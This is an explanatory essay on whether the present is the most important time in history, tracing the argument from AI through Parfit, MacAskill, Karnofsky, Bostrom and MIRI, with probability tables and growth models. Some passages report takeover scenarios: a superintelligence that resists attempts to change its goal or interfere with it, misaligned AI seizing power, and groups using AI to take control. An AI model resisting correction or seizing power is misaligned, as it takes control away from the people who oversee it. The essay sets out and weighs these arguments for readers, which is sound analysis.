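# Is this the most important time in human history? The argument from artificial intelligence and its critics

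## What does it mean to say that now is the most important time?

The hinge of history hypothesis is the view that people alive now, or in the next few centuries, have far more influence over humanity's long-run future than people at other times. The name comes from Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British moral philosopher who believed it. Those who hold the view today mostly base it on artificial intelligence. They expect machines to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, perhaps soon, and think a great deal depends on how that goes. Some critics answer that any such claim about one's own time is too improbable to believe. Others see AI as a powerful technology of a familiar kind, like electricity. However, people mean several things by "the most important time", and evidence against one version of the claim may not count against another.

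### Where the idea comes from

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be ...". In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He said that the world had never changed as fast as in the last two centuries, and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said it now seemed fairly likely to him that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. In that case, he said, only humans could start a civilisation that filled the galaxy for billions of years, and the present might be the most critical part of the history of the universe because "we could blow it, we could end it".

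Parfit offered almost no argument for the claim. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), collected these remarks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) and found that in his written work Parfit "simply asserts" the claim while discussing other things. The exception is a short passage in the talk, where Parfit named a large asteroid as the simplest of several ways human history might end soon and said the danger would be less critical once people had settled other planets.

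MacAskill believes that the astronomer Carl Sagan influenced Parfit. Sagan imagined that on many planets an intelligent species might evolve, discover the laws of nature, and so gain the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, placed humanity in that period now. For the first time, a species on Earth can wipe itself out or leave the planet, and both abilities arose within a few centuries of the planet's 4.5-billion-year history. A visitor arriving at a random moment in that history would have less than one chance in ten million of arriving now. "Our leverage on the future is high just now," Sagan concluded. He took the small probability as a sign of how special the moment is, though sceptics have since cited similar probabilities as a reason to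 doubt such claims.

None of these passages mentions AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the prospect of machines far beyond human intelligence quite possibly the most important challenge humanity has ever faced. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and has since joined the AI company Anthropic, argued in the *Most Important Century* series (2021) on his blog Cold Takes that this century could be the most important ever for humanity. The most likely reason, he wrote, was that advanced AI would speed up science and economic growth and bring on a deeply unfamiliar world sooner than most people imagine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opens *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived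 its "technological adolescence". Amodei thinks humanity is now entering that stage with AI.

### Expected value, longtermism, existential catastrophe

The *expected value* of an action is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. In an example of MacAskill's, the best use of some resource today is certain to produce one unit of good. A person in the future would have a 50% chance of an option worth two units and a 50% chance of one worth half a unit. Passing the resource on has an expected value of 1.25 units, so it is better than using it now. If the chance of the two-unit option were only 10%, the expected value would fall to 0.65 and using the resource now would be better.

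*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the very long-run future are a main, or the main, measure of how good an action is. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and MacAskill estimates that even a billion people per century would mean 10,000 trillion future people. If humanity would otherwise last that long, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million adds ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today, and a longtermist gives those lives great weight. Many people distrust such calculations, and MacAskill concedes that philosophers have no good theory of how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous value.

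A longtermist need not think that the present is special. In an earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill remarked that the same people often hold both views, although the two claims are very different. Someone who cares most about the remote future, but doubts that this century will do much to shape it, could save money or spread good values for the benefit of a more decisive time.

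The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an *existential catastrophe* as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", in a passage quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis. Extinction would qualify, and so would a world tyranny that never ended. A plague that killed half of all people would not qualify if civilisation recovered. Ord does not intend "humanity" to exclude whatever might succeed *Homo sapiens*. Philosophers still disagree about the wording, and Greaves asks in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* whether to define the loss as one of potential or of expected value. The choice matters when a disaster leaves a very good future possible but very unlikely, because the potential survives but most of the expected value is lost.

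### Eventful, pivotal, influential

An important time can simply mean one in which much happens, and by that measure the twentieth century was clearly more important than the seventeenth. But a person who wanted to shape the future would not necessarily have done better to live in the twentieth. The seventeenth century had about a fifth as many people, and MacAskill allows in a 2019 post that a person living then might have had more effect for that reason.

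A time is *pivotal* if the long run would have gone differently had events at that time gone differently. Even a quiet period can be pivotal, and an eventful one may not be if the effects of its upheavals fade within a few generations. MacAskill's list of past candidates includes the age in which today's major religions took shape, the months around the Philadelphia Convention that wrote the American constitution, and the Cold War.

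*Influentialness*, MacAskill's own measure, is the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time rather than investing it for later. Under the 2019 post's definition, one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct use only, to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second. MacAskill proposes a unit that works across the ages, a megajoule of usable energy, which might take the form of grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

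MacAskill illustrates the difference between "influential" and "pivotal" with an imagined hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole future of the human race but no way of knowing it. That person lived at a pivotal time but was not influential, because they could not have turned extra resources into much expected good. Real hunter-gatherers probably could affect the pace of technological progress more than anyone can now, but they could not have known that tinkering with tools was a way to help people thousands of generations later. People alive today could be in the same position with AI. The arrival of very capable machines might settle the long-run future, and those present might have no idea which actions would make it go better.

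Influentialness also concerns what someone could do, whether or not they do it. A person who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics, but kept quiet, counts as highly influential even though they changed nothing. Influentialness also varies from person to person, since a farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make a period special. MacAskill therefore ends up asking about people more than periods, and specifically whether you and I are among, say, the million most influential people who will ever live.

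The definition relies on expected value, which depends on probabilities, and Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, asks whose probabilities to use. Ignorance does not obviously reduce the good that people can do in expectation; it may only keep them from knowing how much they can do. MacAskill says that the probabilities should be our own. But by our probabilities the hunter-gatherer looks influential, since we can see which act would have helped. Mogensen sets out a repair, which is to work out what the person would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had been trying to do the most good, and then use our beliefs to calculate the expected value of that choice. This gives the result MacAskill wanted, that the hunter-gatherer was not influential. Mogensen finds the distinction between spending and investing harder to repair, but that problem matters mostly for the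 debate over whether to act now or save.

### Compared with when, and how long is "now"?

Whether now is the most important time depends on which other times we compare it with. MacAskill chiefly examines the claim that we are among the very most influential people *ever*, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He also considers a restricted claim that compares us only with people of the next thousand years. Nobody can send money back to the founders of the world religions, so, as Mogensen points out, how we rank against them matters to our decisions only as a clue to how we rank against our descendants. In a talk, Ord (2019) asked the weaker question of whether this could be "one of the most influential times that will ever be", which allows for past or future times that are just as influential or more so.

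Mogensen also noticed that MacAskill's claim differs slightly from Parfit's. MacAskill's definition places us at the hinge only if humanity does go on to settle the stars, whereas Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. Parfit cannot have meant what MacAskill describes, because learning that we lived at MacAskill's hinge would let us stop worrying about extinction, since it would entail that extinction will not happen for a very long time. Mogensen would require only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, which someone can accept while fearing that humanity will die out next year. MacAskill does grant that Parfit would more naturally have endorsed the conditional claim that *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries, we will turn out to have been among the most influential people ever.

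Writers also mean different lengths of time by "now". Parfit meant the next few centuries, as did Ord in *The Precipice* (2020). Karnofsky means the century that ends in 2100. MacAskill's paper narrows the period to our own lifetimes, because if the decisive moment comes after we die, we have a reason to pass resources on. Since 2025, people who write about AI have often meant an even shorter period. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, MacAskill said that the next five or ten years "really are a special time", because AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. This was a large change from his earlier argument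 that the hinge claim was quite unlikely. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields might be one or two years away.

If "now" covers a long enough period, the claim can be true without being urgent. Karnofsky draws a timeline of the galaxy on which a civilisation that starts spreading through space in 2100 looks identical to one that starts 100,000 years later, because the gap is less than a pixel wide. We live in an extraordinary, brief period of the galaxy's history in either case, but only the earlier date gives this generation much reason to hurry.

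### What Karnofsky means by "most important"

Karnofsky acknowledges that his slogan is loose, and in an appendix he separates two meanings. In the first, this is the most important century for *humanity* because it is when humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. This could happen if civilisation ends, if AI systems with aims of their own take over, or if "digital people" (computer simulations of human minds) come to outnumber biological humans. This century would then be humanity's best chance to influence what comes afterwards. Other species could have had their own most important century; for chimpanzees, it may have been one in which humans were emerging.

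The more ambitious meaning is that this is the most important century for *all intelligent life in the galaxy*. For this to be true, whoever or whatever takes over must also create very stable civilisations with fixed values, which then fill the galaxy for billions of years. Those values must be sufficiently fixed before 2100.

He gives rough odds for both claims. If people develop AI this century that can automate scientific and technological progress, he gives the claim about humanity at least a 50% chance of being true and the claim about the galaxy at least 25%. In 2021 he forecast about a two-in-three chance that such AI would arrive by 2100. Multiplying these gives overall odds of at least one in three for the first claim and one in six for the second. He says these are loose judgements, but even he, a leading advocate, was not claiming that this is probably the most important time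 in either sense.

Karnofsky also concedes that the choice of a century is somewhat arbitrary. If the first bacteria could talk, they might have said they were living in the most important five-billion-year period, and someone in the Scientific Revolution might have said the same of their millennium. A digital person in 2080 might speak of the most important decade, and more advanced successors might speak of the most important day. "And they could all be right!" he writes. He chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a wake-up call, and he would still consider the series mostly right if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

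### Two pictures behind the claim

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that might lead someone to believe all this. One is called the time of perils, a phrase taken from Sagan. It holds that humanity entered a dangerous period when it built nuclear weapons, and that engineered pathogens and other inventions are making the period more dangerous. The danger is attributed to technology because the risk from natural hazards must be small. Humans have survived some 2,000 centuries, as Ord notes in a talk published by Edge, and they would almost certainly have died out already if natural hazards carried even a 1% risk of extinction per century. (The chance of surviving 2,000 centuries at that rate is about one in 500 million.) On this view, the period will end within a few centuries, either because people learn to control their technology or because they spread to enough planets that no single disaster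 can reach everyone. Until then, the people alive can save or lose everything that would have come afterwards.

The other picture is value lock-in, in which people are approaching a technology that will let whoever is then in charge fix their values for good. MacAskill associates it most closely with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In their version, someone builds a machine that can improve its own intelligence, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. After perhaps days or weeks, it surpasses all of humanity combined. Either its goals or those of the people who control it then determine what happens to every resource within reach, on Earth and beyond. Lock-in does not require a sudden leap, or even AI. The 2019 post quotes C. S. Lewis, who in *The Abolition of Man* imagined one "dominant age" whose people learn to make their descendants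 what they please and so rule everyone born later. Lewis supposed, for the sake of argument, that this age might be the hundredth century, while those who believe in lock-in through AI think it could be the twenty-first.

### What would make the claim false

If the claim is only that an exceptional amount is happening now, a slowdown or a more eventful later century would refute it. It is harder to judge whether now is pivotal, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. The claim that it is pivotal fails if the long-run future would be much the same however people handle AI, perhaps because the machines never become capable enough or because later generations undo this one's decisions. The claim that now is the most pivotal time also fails if a greater turning point lies ahead. MacAskill's candidates include the founding of a world government with a lasting constitution and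 the first settlement of other solar systems.

Even if this time is pivotal, people today may not be exceptionally influential. They would lack such influence if nobody could tell which actions help, or if people a century from now, knowing more, could do more good with the same resources.

Parfit's version, in which the hinge is a time of danger, fails if the danger is small. It also fails if the danger is large and permanent, because humanity then can't expect a long future and the present generation has little to save. If the risk will be higher in some later century, that century has a stronger claim to be the hinge.

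Karnofsky's claim about humanity is wrong if humans are still the main force in world events in 2100. His claim about the galaxy could be wrong even if the first is right, because machines or digital people might take over this century and go on changing their values for a million years. If AI of the sort Amodei describes arrives in 2090 and proves as decisive as he fears, those who pointed to the 2020s and 2030s will have been wrong, but Karnofsky will have been right about the century and Parfit about the next few centuries.

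## How does the argument from AI to a decisive century run?

People who think AI makes the present decisive rely on five premises, whatever stretch of years they mean by "the present". Few write out all five, and most put nearly all their effort into one or two.

1. AI that can do most research and other intellectual work arrives within the period.
2. That AI speeds up change, or gives power to whoever or whatever controls it, far beyond what earlier technologies did.
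3. Some of the possible outcomes are permanent, and they differ enormously in value.
4. Choices that people make now affect which outcome comes about.
5. No later period offers as much influence.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to conclude that AI will dominate the events of the period. Someone could accept this and still think AI won't affect the long run, just as a historian might think steam power remade the nineteenth century but the world would have ended up in much the same place without it.

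The conclusion that AI bears on human survival also requires premise 3, or at least its claim that extinction is possible. It may not require all of premise 1, since AI that could design a lethal virus and do little else might be dangerous enough. Premise 4 makes the danger a reason to act. It is enough to make the present pivotal in MacAskill's sense, but people today are influential only if they can tell which actions help.

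Only the claim that this is the most important time *ever* needs premise 5. A commenter on an animated version of Karnofsky's series, *The Most Important Century*, asked whether it would affect our choices if this were only the 17th most important century. It probably would not affect someone choosing between a career in AI safety and one in, say, local politics, but it could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to spend a fortune now or leave it to people in a later century.

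### From Good to Yudkowsky

The oldest version comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest man at every kind of intellectual work. Since that work includes designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. People often omit this condition when they quote him, but the science-fiction writer Vinge includes it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

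Good moves straight from premise 1 to premise 2. In the passage, he does not argue that the outcome would be permanent or that later generations would have less influence. He concedes that things could go badly by making the machine's docility a condition, but he still thought that human survival depended on building it early.

Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), filled in much of what was missing. He wrote that superintelligence would not be "just another technology", because it would take over inventing all the others. Copying it would cost almost nothing, and it could improve its own code. The step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. The first superintelligence might then have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to interfere with it. It would also have a reason to keep its original goal, since a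 machine built to make paperclips will make fewer if it lets someone change that goal. Bostrom wrote of choosing that first goal that "our entire future may hinge on how we solve these problems."

If all of that is right, premise 5 needs little further argument, because once an unrivalled machine with a fixed goal is in charge, people born later have nothing left to decide. But the argument depends on its most extreme steps. If the transition takes decades, or if many systems of similar strength keep one another in check, the first designers lose their unique position and premise 5 needs separate support.

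Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguishes Good's idea from a general economic speedup. In the economist Robin Hanson's model, an economy run by computer copies of human brains might double in size every few months, but no mind in it is smarter than a human. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI that improves itself gains enough ability to make the next improvement too. In what he calls a fizzle, it does not. Engineers could build an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little more than one because the easy discoveries are gone. Life would continue mostly as before despite human-level AI, so premise 2 would be false even though the technical achievement behind premise 1 was real.

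Yudkowsky himself expects an explosion. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI progress will not pause at the human level. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any person. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to pursue goals that nobody intended, and its leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond quickly and aggressively. In this version of the argument, premise 4 comes down to a single choice, whether to halt AI development.

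A reader of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong replied that AI about as good as humans at broad skills might exist for several years before anything wildly superhuman. People would then face superintelligence in a very different world that already had human-level AI. The objection matters for premise 4 as well as for MIRI's estimate. If human-level systems can help with safety research, some of the influence that MIRI attributes to people today belongs to people a few years from now, though still within this century.

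These writers also disagree about what to do. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could then protect humanity from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology. MIRI wants development to stop. Both think a great deal depends on the choice, so their disagreement does not show that the present isn't pivotal. But at least one of their recommendations would make the future worse, and the easier it is for reasonable people to make that kind of mistake, the less influence people have in MacAskill's sense.

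### Versions that need less

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky reduced his series to three claims. The first is that a stable, digital civilisation could one day spread across the galaxy. The second is that such a civilisation could arrive much sooner than people imagine, because a technology that automated the human part of research might compress 100,000 years of progress into ten, or even one. The third is that AI could be that technology, this century. He calls such an AI PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". A digital scientist of ordinary human ability would be enough if people could run many copies of it at high speed, so PASTA need not be cleverer than Good's cleverest man.

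Much of the series on Cold Takes therefore concerns premises 1 and 2. Karnofsky also argues that the present is already strange. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy larger than today's, so growth must speed up towards some limit, fade or collapse before then. This is a good reason to think that the last two centuries are unusual, but a weak one to expect research-automating AI by 2100, because the limit is thousands of years away.

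He gives less attention to premise 3, lock-in, and calls his treatment of it "one of the more under-developed parts" of the series. He lists it as a weak point, along with the question of how complete automation must be before progress takes off. He thinks most of the spirit of his hypothesis survives without lock-in. The claim that humans will stop being the main force in world events does not depend on it, but his more ambitious claim, about all intelligent life in the galaxy, does.

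In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that humanity could go badly wrong without a runaway machine, and even if AI is perfectly aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intend. A small group could use obedient machines to seize power, someone could build new weapons of mass destruction, or governments could settle the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space in ways that are hard to reverse later. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reject the common view that humanity will either fail at alignment and lose power for good, or succeed and let AI solve its other problems.

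Superintelligent advisers could help with only some of this, because some problems will arise before the advisers exist, and some solutions may work only if people adopt them early. For example, rival powers might agree to share the benefits of AI while none of them knows who will lead, but refuse once one of them is ahead. This gives premise 4 broader support than MIRI does, because there is more than one choice to get right. It also makes premise 5 harder to establish, because a bad law on digital minds might last for centuries and still be corrected by later generations.

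### How close is AI that can do most research?

Every version of the argument needs premise 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the threshold as the point when AI systems can together do almost all the intellectual work that humans do in research, excluding physical work in laboratories. In March 2025 they thought AI would probably reach it within two decades and was fairly likely to do so within "the coming years".

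They relied partly on how fast developers were scaling up. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, wrote grammatical text that was mostly meaningless, while GPT-4, released in 2023, could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. The combined gain from computation and algorithms between the two models was at most about a million-fold. The authors expected at least one more gain of that size before developers ran into shortages of electric power and other limits.

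MacAskill and Moorhouse also noted how quickly AI's abilities had improved. GPT-4 had barely beaten random guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts. The length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models could usually complete, measured by how long a human would take, was doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, models could automate many month-long tasks by some point between 2028 and 2031. But they acknowledged that benchmarks consist of neat, self-contained problems, whereas real researchers must choose what to work on, coordinate with colleagues and wait days for results. The best systems of early 2025 still struggled with long problems that called for creativity and trial and error.

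That weakness has shrunk a great deal. By December 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If the length of these tasks doubles every seven months, models would go from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month in about two and a half years. That would be mid-2029, which is within the range MacAskill and Moorhouse gave.

Still, finishing a day-long software task is far from doing *most* of the intellectual work in research. Anyone who says premise 1 is already true has to show that AI can also choose what to work on and see a project through over months. But progress has been so rapid that those who think premise 1 is decades from being true need to explain why that progress would stop.

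Forecasts are hard to compare because people forecast different things. In February 2025 the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI able to pass a set of intellectual and robotic tests would arrive in mid-2030. The tests included a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades. In January 2026 Amodei estimated that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields was one or two years away.

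Older forecasts have a mixed record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Bostrom more carefully saw no good reason to give a negligible probability to superintelligence arriving within the lifetime of some people alive in 2003. That claim is so modest that nothing has tested it yet.

Karnofsky's forecasts of 2021 may have erred in the other direction. He gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, as well as the two-in-three chance by 2100 that he used in his overall odds. He relied mainly on biological anchors, a method developed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It estimates what it would cost to train an AI model as large as the human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. Karnofsky used the method to put rough bounds on the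 date, though he did not expect developers to build AI that way. He said he would struggle to understand anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, but many well-informed people now put it that high.

Good's mistake shows why it is risky to name a year, and why the length of the period matters. If a prediction for the 2030s were off by 40 years, it would be wrong, but Karnofsky's claim about the century would still hold. With 74 years left, premise 1 would probably stay false until 2100 only if something drastic happened, such as a lasting worldwide ban, a collapse of civilisation or the discovery of an unknown technical barrier. The case for the next ten years is weaker because it depends on recent trends continuing.

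### What five uncertain premises add up to

A long argument can be weak even when each step looks strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises has a probability of 0.8 and that they are independent. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If each premise has a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.03. The more modest conclusions are more likely to be true because they need fewer premises.

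| Conclusion | Premises | At 0.8 each | At 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will dominate events | 1–2 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| AI bears on human survival | 1–3 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Choices now affect the long-run outcome | 1–4 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| This is the most important time ever | 1–5 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

However, the premises are not independent. AI is more likely to speed up change if it can do most research. The right calculation multiplies the probability of premise 1 by the probability of premise 2 *given that premise 1 is true*, then by the probability of premise 3 given that both are true, and so on. Five premises at 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.8 if they are all true in the same cases. If each is false in a different fifth of the possible cases, the joint probability is zero, because there is no case in which all five are true.

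The speed of change affects premises 4 and 5 in opposite ways. Sudden, extreme change would make premise 5 more likely, since it might leave later generations nothing to decide. It would also make premise 4 less likely, because people would have little time to understand what was happening or respond. A slower transition would give people more chances to influence the outcome, but it would give their successors more chances too. So someone who is confident of premise 4 because change will be gradual, and of premise 5 because it will be sudden, is relying on incompatible assumptions.

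Multiplying probabilities also misleads when a premise could be true in several ways. Premise 3 could be true because misaligned AI takes power, because a few people take it with AI's help, or because someone uses AI to make a weapon that kills everyone. If each had an illustrative probability of 0.3 and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 0.66. A critic who refutes only the misaligned AI scenario lowers that figure only to 0.51. Sceptics can also go wrong by dividing the argument into ever more steps. Ten steps at 0.8 each come to about 0.11, but splitting one step in two should not make the conclusion less likely.

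Karnofsky avoids part of the problem because his estimates assume that someone has developed PASTA. Given that, he puts the chance that this is the most important century for humanity at 50% or more, and for the galaxy at 25% or more. So he can properly multiply each estimate by the chance that someone develops PASTA. But each one combines all the premises after the first, so a reader who thinks 50% is too high cannot tell whether they disagree with him about the speed of change, its permanence or the comparison with later centuries.

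### Is the claim too vague to assess?

Becker-Kahn, who read drafts of Karnofsky's posts as a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks there is a more basic problem. Karnofsky never says how to measure the importance of a century, so nobody can compare two centuries or show that he is wrong. His main claim is that this "could" be the most important century, and readers must guess how likely he means. Elsewhere he mentions a 15–30% chance that it is the most important "in one sense or another", which is hard to reconcile with the chance of at least one in three that his other figures imply.

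Becker-Kahn also complains that the claim changes to suit the argument at hand. On Karnofsky's timeline of the galaxy, a delay of 100,000 years hardly matters, which is odd in a series about this century. Karnofsky also says the series would still be importantly right if its title turned out to be wrong, so a critic may wonder what would count against it. Readers may accept the vague version of the claim but reject any precise version.

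In partial defence of Karnofsky, he was writing blog posts for a general audience, and he stated two meanings of his phrase and gave odds for both. But the criticism of the structure is fair, and numbering the premises answers most of it. With the premises separated, we can see that the timeline is evidence that humanity lives early in something very large, but that it gives little support to premise 1 or premise 5. We can also make sense of Karnofsky's fallback position. If he is wrong only about premise 5, he can still conclude that choices made now could affect the long-run future, but he would have to give up the claim in his title.

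The numbered form does less to answer the complaint about measurement. Observers can check premise 1 against the work that AI does, and premise 5 can use MacAskill's definition of influentialness, though it is difficult to apply. Premise 3 remains vague, because people who disagree about what makes a future good will disagree about which outcomes differ "enormously". Premise 2 is easier to make precise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse quantify it as a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

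## Could AI speed up technological change tenfold or more?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect their century of progress in a decade to begin soon after AI matches human researchers. To convey the pace, they imagine in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. People would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If politics had run ten times faster too, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Because people can't think or meet ten times faster, the effect would be more like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a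 day.

### Why total research effort might jump

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and population growth limits how long even that can last. AI's contribution grows much faster because several yearly gains multiply together. Training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms bring a further threefold gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count the improvements that developers make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer. Anthropic informally estimated that these added perhaps another threefold gain a year.

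Models were also becoming cheaper to run. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Just over two years later, a better model cost about four cents for the same amount. The paper estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability usually fell about tenfold a year. The hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so companies could run about 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability each year.

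Total research could jump suddenly even if AI's contribution grew at a constant rate. Suppose AI does a thousandth as much research as people do, which hardly anyone would notice. If its contribution grew 25-fold a year, AI would do 2.5% as much research as people after one year, about 60% as much after two, and more than 15 times as much after three.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. That is true, but growth of 2,400% a year would fall to 24%. That is too slow for a century of progress in a decade, which by their own model requires research effort to roughly double every year.

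The model is a standard one from growth economics. Let S be research effort and A the level of technology. Then

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

where α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so that a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. Dividing by A^2.4 allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Since 1930 the effective number of researchers has risen about twentyfold while technology has improved at a roughly constant rate.

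To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21-fold, then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. After a decade, it would be 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620 times today's effort. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Once AI matches people, research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, this produces more than 300 years' worth of progress.

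Much of that surplus depends on the form of the equation. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that can only be done one after another. Ten million times as much research effort then makes technology grow by 19.6% a year, against the 15% they need, and this version doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear". They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided there is no agreement to slow AI down.

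Leading companies publish little about their training runs, so in 2026 it is easier to track what models can do than what goes into them. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, and found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. It also reports that scores have risen 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with 6 points a year for other models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, down from every seven.

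This evidence comes mostly from tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI found the acceleration in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models by rewarding correct answers, and warns that it may not extend to other tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

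### When AI improves AI

The conservative scenario leaves out the possibility that interested Good most, which is that AI could do the research that improves AI. Even if nobody built another computer chip, AI systems could find ways to make AI software more efficient. The same chips could then run more or better AI systems, which would find further improvements. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop.

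Many inventions help to improve themselves a little. The first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914, presumably saved time for the engineers designing its successor, but this did not set off runaway progress in photocopiers. Whether this feedback loop can sustain itself in AI depends on the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, usually called *r*.

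Suppose the hardware is fixed, AI does all the research, and the total amount of research ever done on AI software doubles in 12 months. If r = 1.2, efficiency rises over that time by a factor of 2^1.2, or 2.3, so the same chips do 2.3 times as much research per month. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research, but at the faster rate it takes only 87% as long, or 10.4 months. The next doubling takes 87% of that, and so on.

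If r = 0.8, the first doubling raises efficiency only 1.74-fold. The second doubling requires twice as much work, but the workforce has less than doubled, so it takes 15% longer than the first. If r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of cumulative research | Months taken if r = 1.2 | Months taken if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 15.8 |
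| 5th | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 41.8 |
| Time for all ten | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |
| Total gain in efficiency | about 4,100-fold | about 260-fold |

With r at 1.2, even an infinite number of doublings would take less than eight years. Software can't keep doubling forever, so r has to fall below 1 at some point. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, and that the best possible software would be more efficient than a brain. If so, software has a great deal of room to improve, but nobody knows how much better it would get before returns started to fall.

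Even if r is below 1, software could improve very quickly, because companies keep adding hardware. Suppose computing power doubles once a year and r is 0.8. Software efficiency then settles at four doublings a year, since the AI workforce doubles five times a year (once from hardware and four times from software) and 0.8 × 5 = 4. That is a 16-fold annual gain, compared with about threefold in the recent past. Such progress would depend on chip factories and power stations, which governments can see and regulate.

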